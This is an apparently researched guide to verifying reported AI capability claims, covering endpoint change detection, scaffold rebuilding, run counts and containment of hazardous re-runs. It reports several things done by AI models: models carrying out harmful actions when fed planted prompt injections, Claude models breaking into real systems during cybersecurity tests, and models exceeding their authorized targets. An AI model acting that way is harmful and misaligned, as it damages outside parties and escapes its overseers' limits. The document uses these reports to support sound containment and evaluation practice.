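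In tests on altered copies of nine small models, B3IT reached an accuracy of 0.90 at $2.20 a year. The next best test that relied on text alone scored 0.61 at the same cost. The team then ran daily checks on 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's own records explain one of these changes. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different Mistral model with 14 billion. The endpoints were cheap, averaging $0.38 per million input tokens, so leading commercial models may change more or less often.

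B3IT is also harder to use on the newest models. It needs a temperature at or near 0, which users of GPT-6 Astra cannot set. It also needs the first token the model produces, which the team could not see on two endpoints because the provider hid the model's reasoning.

Endpoint fingerprinting avoids both requirements but takes many more requests. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a system called Stability Monitor that sends a fixed set of ordinary prompts 800 times in total and collects a few tokens from each reply. Software converts every reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, such that replies with similar meanings end up close together. For each prompt, the system then computes the energy distance between the old replies X and the new replies Y:

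E = 2 × (average distance between an X and a Y) − (average distance between two Xs) − (average distance between two Ys).

If both sets come from the same distribution, replies are as far from each other within a set as they are between sets, and E is close to 0. The system sums E over all prompts and computes a p-value by shuffling, as in log probability tracking. It then accumulates evidence over successive fingerprints, so a small but lasting shift eventually triggers an alarm.

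Leshin and colleagues tried this on models they hosted themselves. The first fingerprint after the change was enough to detect a switch to another model family, a newer version, different serving software or 8-bit compression. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints.

Fingerprinting can also compare providers, because the prompts are the same for every endpoint. In November 2025, the team compared several companies that served Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Each company's fingerprints resembled its own earlier ones more than any other company's, so the model behaved measurably differently depending on who served it. Moonshot's own endpoint stayed stable, but nearly every fingerprint from another provider, DeepInfra, set off an alarm. A verifier testing a claim about an open-weight model should therefore use the reporter's provider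 if possible, and treat a failure to reproduce the result on another provider with caution.

### What these tests leave open

All of these tests compare an endpoint's behavior on two dates, and the verifier usually starts work after the first. If nobody recorded a baseline when the reporter ran the demonstration, a later test cannot show whether the endpoint has changed since. A public monitoring record, such as those Leshin and colleagues publish in a web application called Stability Arena, can sometimes serve as the baseline if it covers the right endpoint and dates. For an open-weight model, the verifier can run the published parameters on separate hardware and compare the result with the endpoint, though differences in hardware and serving software may cause a false alarm. Reporters could provide a baseline for a few cents by running one of these tests on the day of the demonstration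 and including the output with their materials.

A baseline is worth recording even when it comes too late for the original runs. If the verifier's own runs will take three weeks, checking the model before the first and again after the last can reveal a change in between. An undetected change would mix results from two different systems in one success rate.

Finding no change is only partly reassuring. A test that looks at the first token can miss a change that makes long answers shorter. The prompt "x" contains nothing that would trigger a classifier for hacking requests, so a provider could tighten its safeguards without affecting the test. The test would also miss a change like the one Anthropic made to its page-fetching tool in October 2026, because the model itself stayed the same.

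An alarm is also hard to interpret, because the test does not identify the cause. When Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. A hardware change would rarely make a capable model incapable. A model's behavior can change noticeably while its ability stays the same. After a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou led many people to think that GPT-4 was getting worse, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that its capabilities had declined. GPT-4 had started responding differently to certain prompts, so users needed slightly different wording to get the same performance. A change like that could still cause a failure for a verifier who has to reuse the reporter's exact prompt.

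Finding out whether the ability itself has changed requires measuring it repeatedly with a fixed set of tasks. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes a one-person project that does this for Claude Opus 5.5. The developer first screened 2,336 exam questions by asking the model each one four times. About 97% were useless for detecting small changes because the model always got them right or always got them wrong. The final panel had 78 questions that the model sometimes answered correctly. It scored 58.4%, 59.2% and 57.1% in three successive ten-day periods. Neither later score differed enough from the first to count as a change under a rule the developer had registered in advance.

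The score in the last period was 1.5 points lower than in the first, with a standard error of 1.8, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. Thirty days of testing therefore rule out a large decline on exam questions but provide little evidence about long agent tasks. To check a particular capability, a verifier would do better with a small set of related tasks that the model completes about half the time.

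The four approaches make different demands on the endpoint and on the verifier's budget.

| Approach | What the endpoint must allow | Requests for each later check | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities in the response | 10 to 24 | The same number |
| B3IT | A temperature near 0 and a visible first token | 15 | 250, plus the search for border inputs |
| Fingerprinting | Ordinary text | 800 short ones | The same number |
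| Question panel | Ordinary text | 90 a day, including 12 control questions | Ten days of scores |

For a model such as GPT-6 Astra, only the last two are available. Few verifiers will want to run a panel for weeks, so most will fingerprint the model before and after the runs and check the returned identifiers and the provider's release notes.

### Running the demonstration on a successor

If the original model is no longer available, a verifier can test its successor, but this tests a different claim, that a current model has the capability. That claim is sometimes more useful to check, for instance when a developer has to decide on safeguards for the model it sells today. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* uses the term "claim currency" for how well evidence still supports a conclusion after the models and the systems around them have changed. An old result can be poor evidence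 about models in general even if it remains the best evidence about the model it tested.

People often treat a finding about one model as a finding about generative AI in general. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of an April 2026 paper that concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on certain kinds of biology question. The researchers had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

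Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, measured how quickly such general conclusions go out of date. They took 50 widely cited findings, on subjects from arithmetic to social bias, and tested them on 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they used the same set-up on all the models and fitted a trend line of the effect against release date. They then divided the trend's value on September 30, 2026 by the effect in the original paper. A ratio of 1 means that the effect is as strong as originally reported, and 0 means that it has vanished. They called a finding expired if the ratio was a fifth or less.

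| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Models miscount letters, invent citations, or drop a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Models give in to jailbreaks, or favor longer answers when judging |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly findings about preferences and judgment |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Models acting as judges prefer their own output |

One expired finding, from a 2023 study, was that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and both rarely invented citations. The verdicts are based on the trend across the panel, so an expired effect can still be strong in an individual model, and some models still invent citations.

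The 44% would be a poor estimate of how often a reported capability will fail to appear in a newer model. Most of the expired findings were about things that models could *not* do, and they expired because models improved. A claim that a model *can* do something should usually remain true after the same improvement. If a newer model fails at a task that the older one reportedly managed, the more likely causes are a safeguard, a lower default for reasoning effort, a prompt that no longer suits the model, or an error in the original report. Jailbreaks, however, exploit weaknesses that developers try to remove, so a reported jailbreak that fails on a newer model may well have worked on the original.

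If a retired model's successor completes the task, that is only weak evidence for the original claim, because the ability may be new. Success by the retired model's predecessor in the same set-up is stronger evidence, because the retired model could then probably do the task too, unless its developer had weakened that skill while improving others, as may have happened between the two versions of o3.

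A successor may also fail because the verifier has rebuilt the demonstration wrongly. Queen and Zou include reproduction checks in their method, and a verifier with a single claim needs some equivalent. The simplest is to run the rebuilt set-up on another model that the reporter tested and that is still available, often an open-weight one, and see whether the result roughly matches the reported one. If it does not, the verifier should repair the set-up before drawing any conclusion from the successor's failure.

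## Rebuilding the scaffold, tools and environment

After obtaining the right model, the verifier has to recreate the code and machines it was run with. This is easy if the reporter shares the scaffold at a named commit. Some reporters only outline it, as Carlini and colleagues did for the scaffold behind the Claude Mythos findings. The verifier then has to build a substitute and find out how much the missing details affect the results.

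### How far a scaffold can move a result

Some of the largest measured effects of changing the scaffold come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games that ARC Prize launched in March 2026. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with a human baseline, and 100% means that it finished every level at least as efficiently as the baseline. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on November 17, 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached this score with a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's service but scored 70.3% with the standard one. The gap was wider for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% with an adapted scaffold and 49.8% with the standard one.

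The choice of scaffold can also change which model ranks first. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard scaffold with 81.2%, but the results page lists it at 97.72%, behind GPT-6.2. That page does not identify the scaffold used for each score. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, but the July score comes from the standard scaffold and the September score from the adapted one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows a smaller rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, when both models use the standard scaffold.

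Most published effects are smaller and harder to tell from chance. In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted hostile instructions in the files, emails and web pages that an AI assistant reads at work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the harmful action in 40.0% of cases under OpenClaw, a popular open-source scaffold, and in 48.6% under another, Nanobot. With at most 120 cases per scaffold, chance could produce a gap of that size. The instructions worked best in files under OpenClaw and in emails under Nanobot.

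A scaffold may also suit one version of a model better than the next. In *AgentSPEX*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on the same 500 software bugs, first with Claude Opus 4.5 and then with the newer Opus 4.6. Scores fell by 1.2 percentage points for mini-SWE-agent, 6.8 for Live-SWE-agent and 0.2 for the team's own agent, also called AgentSPEX. Only the 6.8-point fall is large enough to suggest more than noise. Wang and colleagues argue that agents break more easily when their prompts are mixed with program code, but their own agent keeps the two apart, so they have an interest in that explanation. Whatever the cause, a verifier who has to use a successor model may need to adjust the scaffold too.

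### Choices that reports leave out

Eight choices often go unreported. The last column of the table gives signs that a verifier can look for in the reporter's transcripts.

| Choice | How it acts | Signs in a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt assembly | The scaffold joins instructions, task, notes and examples into one request, and their wording and order affect what the model does. | The full text of the first request |
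| Tool descriptions | The model chooses tools by their descriptions, so it may ignore a useful tool with a vague one. | Tools the model never calls |
| Long histories | The scaffold deletes or summarizes old messages, and the model loses what they contained. | Sudden drops in input tokens; repeated searches |
| Retries | Repeating a failed step or run gives the model extra chances. | Duplicate steps; gaps in run numbers |
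| Parallel attempts | The scaffold makes several attempts and a selector submits one. | Overlapping timestamps; a bill larger than the transcript explains |
| Reasoning effort | The model reasons for longer or shorter before each action. | Counts of reasoning tokens |
| Time and token limits | A limit stops slow runs, and a warning about it may make the model hurry. | Failed runs that all end at the same point |
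| Error messages | "Line 40: missing bracket" tells the model what to repair, but "failed" leaves it guessing. | Tool results after failed calls |

A public scaffold's prompt can change while its name stays the same. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* reports that the default system prompt was reworded during testing of Claude Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, to invite the model to carry notes forward and to make clear that the scaffold would execute the last action mentioned. Someone who used "the standard scaffold" before this change would have sent the model different instructions from someone who used it afterward.

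A description such as "the agent followed a five-step workflow" can also fit two very different programs. Wang and colleagues wrote step-by-step workflows for GPT-5 and tested them in two versions. In one, the scaffold enforced the steps by giving the model one at a time. In the other, the whole workflow went into the prompt and the model could interpret it freely. On 403 questions about AI research papers, GPT-5 scored 43.7% with enforced steps, 33.8% with the workflow in the prompt, and 37.2% with no workflow.

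GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2026, largely because of how the standard scaffold handled long histories. The scores were so low that OpenAI's staff read through the model's attempts, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what they found. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of moves and brief notes. When the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also began deleting the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarizes old messages. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI published no separate score for each change, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

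ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. It now publishes scores with and without those settings. The standard scaffold is better for comparing models under equal conditions, and the adapted one is better for showing what a customer could get from a particular model. A verifier testing whether a dangerous ability exists usually needs the adapted scaffold.

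*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, once with a plain scaffold and once with one that added a memory of earlier events. For every model, the added memory either lowered the score on long tasks or made no difference. A verifier therefore shouldn't assume that an elaborate scaffold will produce the model's best score.

Parallel attempts can turn a weak result into a strong one. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the scaffold makes k independent attempts, and the selector picks a correct one with probability q whenever there is one, the success rate is

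P = q × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ].

Suppose a model succeeds on 15% of single attempts (p = 0.15), and the scaffold makes six attempts (k = 6) and submits one. If the selector always picks a correct attempt when there is one, the success rate is 62%. If it does so only 60% of the time (q = 0.6), the rate is 37%. A verifier who makes single attempts will get 15%, so they need to know how many attempts the scaffold made and how the selector chose among them. A selector that has access to the grader's score is close to perfect, but nobody using the model on a new problem would have one.

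Spending limits can differ in scope as well as size. ARC Prize spent more than $10,000 testing Opus 4.8 on 55 games, which exceeded its limit for the whole test, and decided to cap the cost of each game in future. A few hard games can use up most of an overall budget, whereas under a per-game cap each of them fails once it reaches the cap.

### Starting with the simplest version

The verifier should first build the simplest scaffold that fits the reporter's description. Its core is a short loop of model calls and tool calls, like the one in AgentSPEX. The verifier adds to this loop only what the description mentions, such as a browser or a second model that checks the work.

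If the simple scaffold succeeds, that confirms a claim that the model can do the task at all, and most of the missing details no longer matter. If it fails, the verifier can check for faults more easily because the program is short. Another team can also read it in an afternoon and object to particular choices.

A simple scaffold should still follow the provider's advice on how to call the model. For its recent models, OpenAI recommends its newer interface, the Responses API, with retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI says it has traced earlier low scores on other public benchmarks to generic scaffolds that dropped the model's reasoning. Omitting these settings puts the model at a disadvantage, even if the scaffold looks neutral.

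### Checking the rebuild against a known score

Before trying the reporter's task, the verifier should run the rebuilt scaffold on tasks that already have a published score for the same model. These tasks should need similar tools and run for a similar length of time. A scaffold that works on ten-step tasks may still lose the history on a 300-step task.

It is best to check the rebuilt scaffold in two stages. The verifier first runs the published scaffold, unmodified, on a sample of the benchmark it was originally tested on. A low score suggests a problem with the verifier's machines, account, settings or grader. The verifier then runs the rebuilt scaffold on the same sample, and any new shortfall probably comes from the rebuild. Without the first stage, the verifier could mistake the effects of a slow network connection for those of a bad prompt.

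A small sample can reveal only large faults. If the published score is 77% and the verifier runs 50 tasks, any score from about 65% to 89% is consistent with a perfect rebuild. A sample of that size is enough to catch discarded reasoning on ARC-AGI-3, but not a fault that lowers the score by five points. If the benchmark publishes results for each task, the verifier can learn more from fewer runs by choosing tasks that the model almost always solves. When the model solves each of 20 tasks 98% of the time, a perfect rebuild would fail three or more of them less than 1% of the time.

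Wang and colleagues ran such a check on Live-SWE-agent with Opus 4.5 and got 78.0%, then averaged this with the score its developers had published. A verifier should report the two numbers separately, because the gap between them shows how well the local set-up works. Khanal and colleagues tested their scaffolds and scoring on 19 tasks before starting a study of more than 23,000 runs. A test that small adds little work to a study of that size and can catch problems before the main runs begin.

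Passing the check shows that the rebuild works, but the rebuild may still differ from the reporter's scaffold, which may have had a feature that helps only on the reporter's task.

### Varying the unknown choices

If the simple version fails on the reporter's task, the verifier changes the undisclosed choices one at a time and returns each to its starting value before changing the next. On current evidence, a sensible order is:

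1. Whether the scaffold keeps the model's reasoning, and how it handles long histories.
2. Reasoning effort and the limit on output.
3. Time, memory and processing power.
4. The number of attempts and the selector.
5. The wording of prompts.
6. Tool descriptions and error messages.

The transcripts may justify a different order. If every failed run stops at the time limit, the limit comes first. If the model refuses the task, prompt wording should move up, since Weidener and colleagues found that a new system prompt could shift refusal rates by more than 80 percentage points.

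Testing eight choices with two options each takes nine set-ups if you change one choice at a time, and 256 if you test every combination. But the effect of one choice can depend on another, as ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6 Astra show, and changing one at a time can miss this.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
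| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points in the standard scaffold but made little difference in the adapted one, partly because scores near 100% have no room to rise. A verifier who varied effort only in the adapted scaffold would miss its effect in the standard one. In the standard scaffold, the model also did better with no reasoning than with low effort. The medium-effort run there cost about $48,000 and the maximum-effort run about $26,000, so a fixed budget could run out sooner at medium effort. When two choices plausibly affect each other, as effort and memory do, the verifier should test two settings of each in all four combinations.

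Replaying part of an earlier run can reduce the cost. The AgentSPEX scaffold can load a chosen number of steps from a saved run and continue live from there, so a verifier can test a new error message at the step where it appears without rerunning the 40 steps before it. This works only for choices that take effect late in the run, because a choice such as a new system prompt would have changed the early steps too.

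When a verifier tries many versions of the setup, the best result tends to overstate the true success rate. Suppose the verifier tests eight versions with five runs each, and every version has a true success rate of 20%. The best-looking one will show about 47% on average, purely by luck. A real success in any version still supports the claim that the model can do the task. To claim how often it succeeds, the verifier has to choose one version, run it again from scratch and report only the new runs.

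### Environment drift and the substitution log

An environment can stop matching the original even if nobody edits it, because the outside software it depends on can change after release. Buchanan, Linderman and Re name this drift as one source of the defects in Terminal-Bench. They also found that, on the tasks they changed, about 29% of the tokens used in failed trials were wasted on work that proved solvable in the corrected version.

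An image of the reporter's environment prevents most drift. Without one, the verifier can install the package versions current on the date of the original run and keep local copies. Even careful papers can be unclear about versions. Wei and colleagues give OpenClaw's version as 2026.3.11 in one place and 2026.3.12 in another. The verifier can then ask which version was used, or run the known-score check on both.

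The web is harder to freeze. Khanal and colleagues used live searches for their research tasks and had the grader accept approximate answers, such as a number within a range, in case pages had changed. By the time a verifier runs the agent, the reporter's announcement may also be online with the solution in it, and an agent that finds it will appear to reproduce the result. The verifier can avoid this by using saved copies of pages from before the announcement. If none exist, the verifier can block the announcement and search the transcripts for signs of it.

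Computing resources belong in the same record. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarizes an Anthropic study that tested six resource configurations on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found a 6-point gap. Anthropic puts the probability that chance alone would produce a gap that large below 1%. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than needed, then chose reasonable limits that left the scores unchanged. Agents now time out less often, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or replies that exceed the output limit. A verifier who does not know the reporter's hardware can likewise start with generous resources and reduce them only if the result might depend on having so much.

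The verifier should log every difference from the original as soon as they introduce it. Here is part of a log for a hypothetical rebuild of a bug-fixing demonstration.

| Part | Original | Rebuild | Likely effect | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long histories | "Summarized", method unknown | Provider's compaction | Unclear | 6 of 20 runs succeed, against 5 of 20 with deletion |
| Web access | Live | Pages saved before the announcement | May hurt | None |
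| Memory | Unknown | 16 GB | May help | 5 of 20 runs succeed with 8 GB |
| Compiler | Version 14.1 | Version 14.2 | Probably none | The program's own tests pass with both |

A substitution that looks trivial can matter, depending on the task. When OpenAI rebuilt the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold, it set the history limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. OpenAI said this made little difference because the history is mostly grids, in which each character is one token. In a task with English prose, at about 3.5 characters per token, the same change would let the model keep about 3.5 times as much history.

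### How much tuning is fair

A verifier who tunes the scaffold too little mistakes its faults for the model's, while too much tuning makes the result depend on the verifier's own skill. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games varied widely with the setup. It scored 13.3% with the standard scaffold and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* reports 95.35% with a scaffold called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it.

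The three figures measure different things. OpenAI's settings are general and would help with almost any long task, while Schema contains its builders' idea of how to solve this kind of game. When a game scored below 80, they also reran it at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better score, so the result includes some selection by the grader. ARC Prize had not verified the result. It is good evidence that Sol can play these games inside Schema, but weak evidence that Sol would have found the method alone.

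The PRO-LONG scaffold let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, which the model used to build its own map readers, planners and search programs for the games. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such help. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise reports Terminal-Bench scores for each combination of model and agent, not for models alone.

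A verifier can always fairly make repairs that would help on any task, such as using recommended settings, fixing broken tools, making error messages readable and providing enough memory. Task-specific help is fair only up to the amount the reporter used. For example, the rebuild may include an instruction to search for a certain class of bug if the reporter's scaffold included one, but adding that instruction otherwise would test a different claim.

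The verifier should also tune the scaffold on similar tasks, then freeze it before running the reporter's task. The written plan should cap the tuning, for example at three working days or ten versions. The write-up should give the success rate before and after tuning, so that readers can see whether the ability appeared at once or only after tuning. If the verifier reaches the cap without a success, someone who believes the claim can propose the next change.

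### Containing a hazardous re-run

A scaffold that gives a capable model tools and a hard goal can cause harm outside the test. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

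A verifier is at particular risk of repeating this mistake, because rebuilding a demonstration means configuring an unfamiliar environment from incomplete notes. The incidents suggest several checks before the model starts:

- **Test the isolation from inside.** A small program in the environment should try to reach an outside address that the verifier controls, and fail. The verifier should repeat this for every tool that can open a connection, and after every change to the set-up.
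- **Enforce the block from outside.** The network should refuse all traffic by default, at a point where the agent cannot change the rules. The scaffold can run on a separate machine, so that only the scaffold contacts the model's provider.
- **Turn off the provider's own web tools.** Search and page-fetching tools may run on the provider's computers, where the verifier's firewall has no effect.
- **Use invented targets.** The names, addresses and passwords in the test should not belong to anything real, so that a leak has nowhere obvious to go.
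- **Watch and stop.** Any attempted outside connection should raise an alarm and end the run automatically.

None of these checks depends on what the prompt tells the model. Telling a model that it is in a simulation may even weaken a safeguard, because a model that believes this has less reason to stop when it encounters a real system.

Some demonstrations require an environment the model can act on. Wei and colleagues gave each run a fresh virtual machine and intercepted every outward action, such as sending an email, logging it without letting it take effect. Starting fresh also prevents files left by one run from contaminating the evidence from the next. The setup is less realistic, since intercepted messages get no natural reply and saved web pages can differ from the live web. These differences belong in the substitution log, and the verifier should accept them even if they make a failure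 harder to interpret.

A faulty rebuild can be hazardous because a missing file or broken tool can make a solvable task impossible, and a model facing a difficult or impossible task may go beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of this behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The known-score check and a dry run on a harmless task should therefore come before any hazardous run.

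A good score on such a test does not justify relaxing the isolation, because newer versions can behave differently. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes mission creep as common in GPT-6.2 Astra. The verifier should also read the transcripts of contained runs for escape attempts. ARC Prize did this for Astra's runs in PRO-LONG and saw none. If the verifier cannot isolate the environment and confirm the isolation, it is safer to give the written plan to an organization that can, such as a government AI security institute.

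## Random variation and the number of runs

Even a perfect rebuild will not give the same result every time. If a model succeeds in 8% of runs, a verifier who runs it five times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no successes. The verifier needs enough independent runs to tell a rare success from a false report.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Answers to the same prompt differ at temperatures above 0 because the serving software draws each token at random. They often differ at 0 too, because the probabilities shift slightly from one request to the next.

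The shift comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A language model computes a huge number of long sums for every token.

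Graphics chips split these sums into pieces and work on the pieces in parallel. In ordinary use of a language model, the order of the additions changes because a server handles requests from several users together, in a batch, and its software splits the sums differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines Lab article by Horace He, shows that the order does not depend on which pieces happen to finish first, as a common explanation holds. When he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the result was exactly the same each time.

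He measured the effect with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. He got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". He then switched to batch-invariant code, which adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

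Rounding changes a token only when the top two candidates are almost tied, as they are in the border inputs that Chauvin and colleagues use to detect changes in a model. Such near-ties are rare, but a long answer is more likely to contain one.

Batch-invariant code is slower. In a test with a smaller Qwen model and 1,000 short answers, the usual software took 26 seconds, He's first batch-invariant version took 55 and an improved one took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. The slowdown can also affect other users. In *LLM-42* (2026), Gond, Kamath and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower code, and the total fell to about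 415. A provider with thousands of customers has little reason to accept that. The slowdown is shrinking, though. *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of each batch instead of making all the code batch-invariant, and reports 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant serving.

### What a verifier can hold fixed

A verifier who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can remove nearly all of this variation. vLLM, another open-source serving program, has a single setting for this. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta version and lists the models its developers have checked, including several from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families. The setting also works above temperature 0 if the request includes a seed, the number that starts the random number generator. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed alone makes the random draws repeatable but does not stop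 the probabilities from shifting. The verifier should also keep the same chips and software versions, because changing either can alter the arithmetic.

Caching is a second source of variation, and it matters most for agents, whose scaffolds resend the whole conversation at every step. To save time, most servers reuse stored calculations for the earlier part, which can change the order of the additions. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes 80 agent tasks run on rented hardware at temperature 0, one request at a time so that batch size could not vary. With caching off, every token and log probability repeated exactly in all ten set-ups. With caching on, Qwen2.5-7B took a different path in 37.4% of the tasks when its parameters used 16 bits each, and in 82.5% when they used about four. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, caching changed which problems models got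 right but had no detectable effect on overall accuracy. A verifier who needs exact repetition should turn caching off or restore the cache to the same state before each run.

Repeating a run exactly helps to find faults in a rebuild, but it can't measure a success rate, because 30 runs with the same seed will give the same result 30 times if nothing else varies. The verifier should give each run a different seed and record it, so that someone else can reproduce any of the runs.

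Commercial endpoints offer much less control. Google Cloud describes responses at temperature 0 as "mostly deterministic". Microsoft warns that some variation is common even between requests with the same seed and system fingerprint, a code that identifies the server configuration. OpenAI promised only a "best effort" when it introduced seeds in 2023. In a forum thread titled *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user points out that OpenAI's newer interface has no seed setting.

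A setting can also be ignored without causing an error. Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, so the gateway OpenRouter ignores any temperature sent with a request to that model. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for Claude 5 Sonnet. A script written for an older Claude model may therefore ask for a temperature of 0, run normally and get ordinary random sampling.

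If the endpoint accepts a temperature, the verifier should copy the reporter's value instead of choosing 0 to reduce noise. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the open-weight coding model DeepSWE-preview on 500 programming tasks, ten times at a temperature of 0 and ten times at 1. It solved 20.4% of the tasks at 0 and 31.4% at 1, and its scores varied between runs by about the same amount at both temperatures. Another model, Devstral 2, did equally well at both. Setting the temperature to 0 could therefore remove much of the ability the verifier is trying to test without making the results much more repeatable.

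### How one early difference grows

Once two answers differ by one token, they rarely match again. Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to a model one at a time, then sent them again to a busy server. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but after it most pairs shared almost no further stretches of text.

In an agent, a changed word can lead to a different command, and the result of that command can send the agent in another direction. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature 0 in which the model Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a widely used web framework. The runs matched for 93 tokens and split at token 94, where one wrote "Let me search for" and the other "Let me check". The first run then looked in one file and later put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched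 the whole folder, read more of the code and succeeded.

Lowering the temperature only delayed the first difference between runs. For DeepSWE-preview, the median position of that difference was token 5 at a temperature of 1 and token 56 at 0, which is still very early in a run of thousands of tokens. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, found the most variation on complex tasks that involve several applications, where the agent has more decisions to make.

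More capable models do not necessarily vary less from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it, and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistency was still low in the most recent models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

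### How many runs to plan

If a model succeeds with probability p in each run, it fails with probability 1 − p. The probability that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one success, this must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

At a success rate of 8%, the formula gives 35.9, so the verifier needs 36 runs. For small rates, 3/p is a good approximation.

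| True success rate | Runs for an 80% chance of a success | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 20% | 8 | 14 | 21 |
| 8% | 20 | 36 | 56 |
| 3% | 53 | 99 | 152 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 | 459 |

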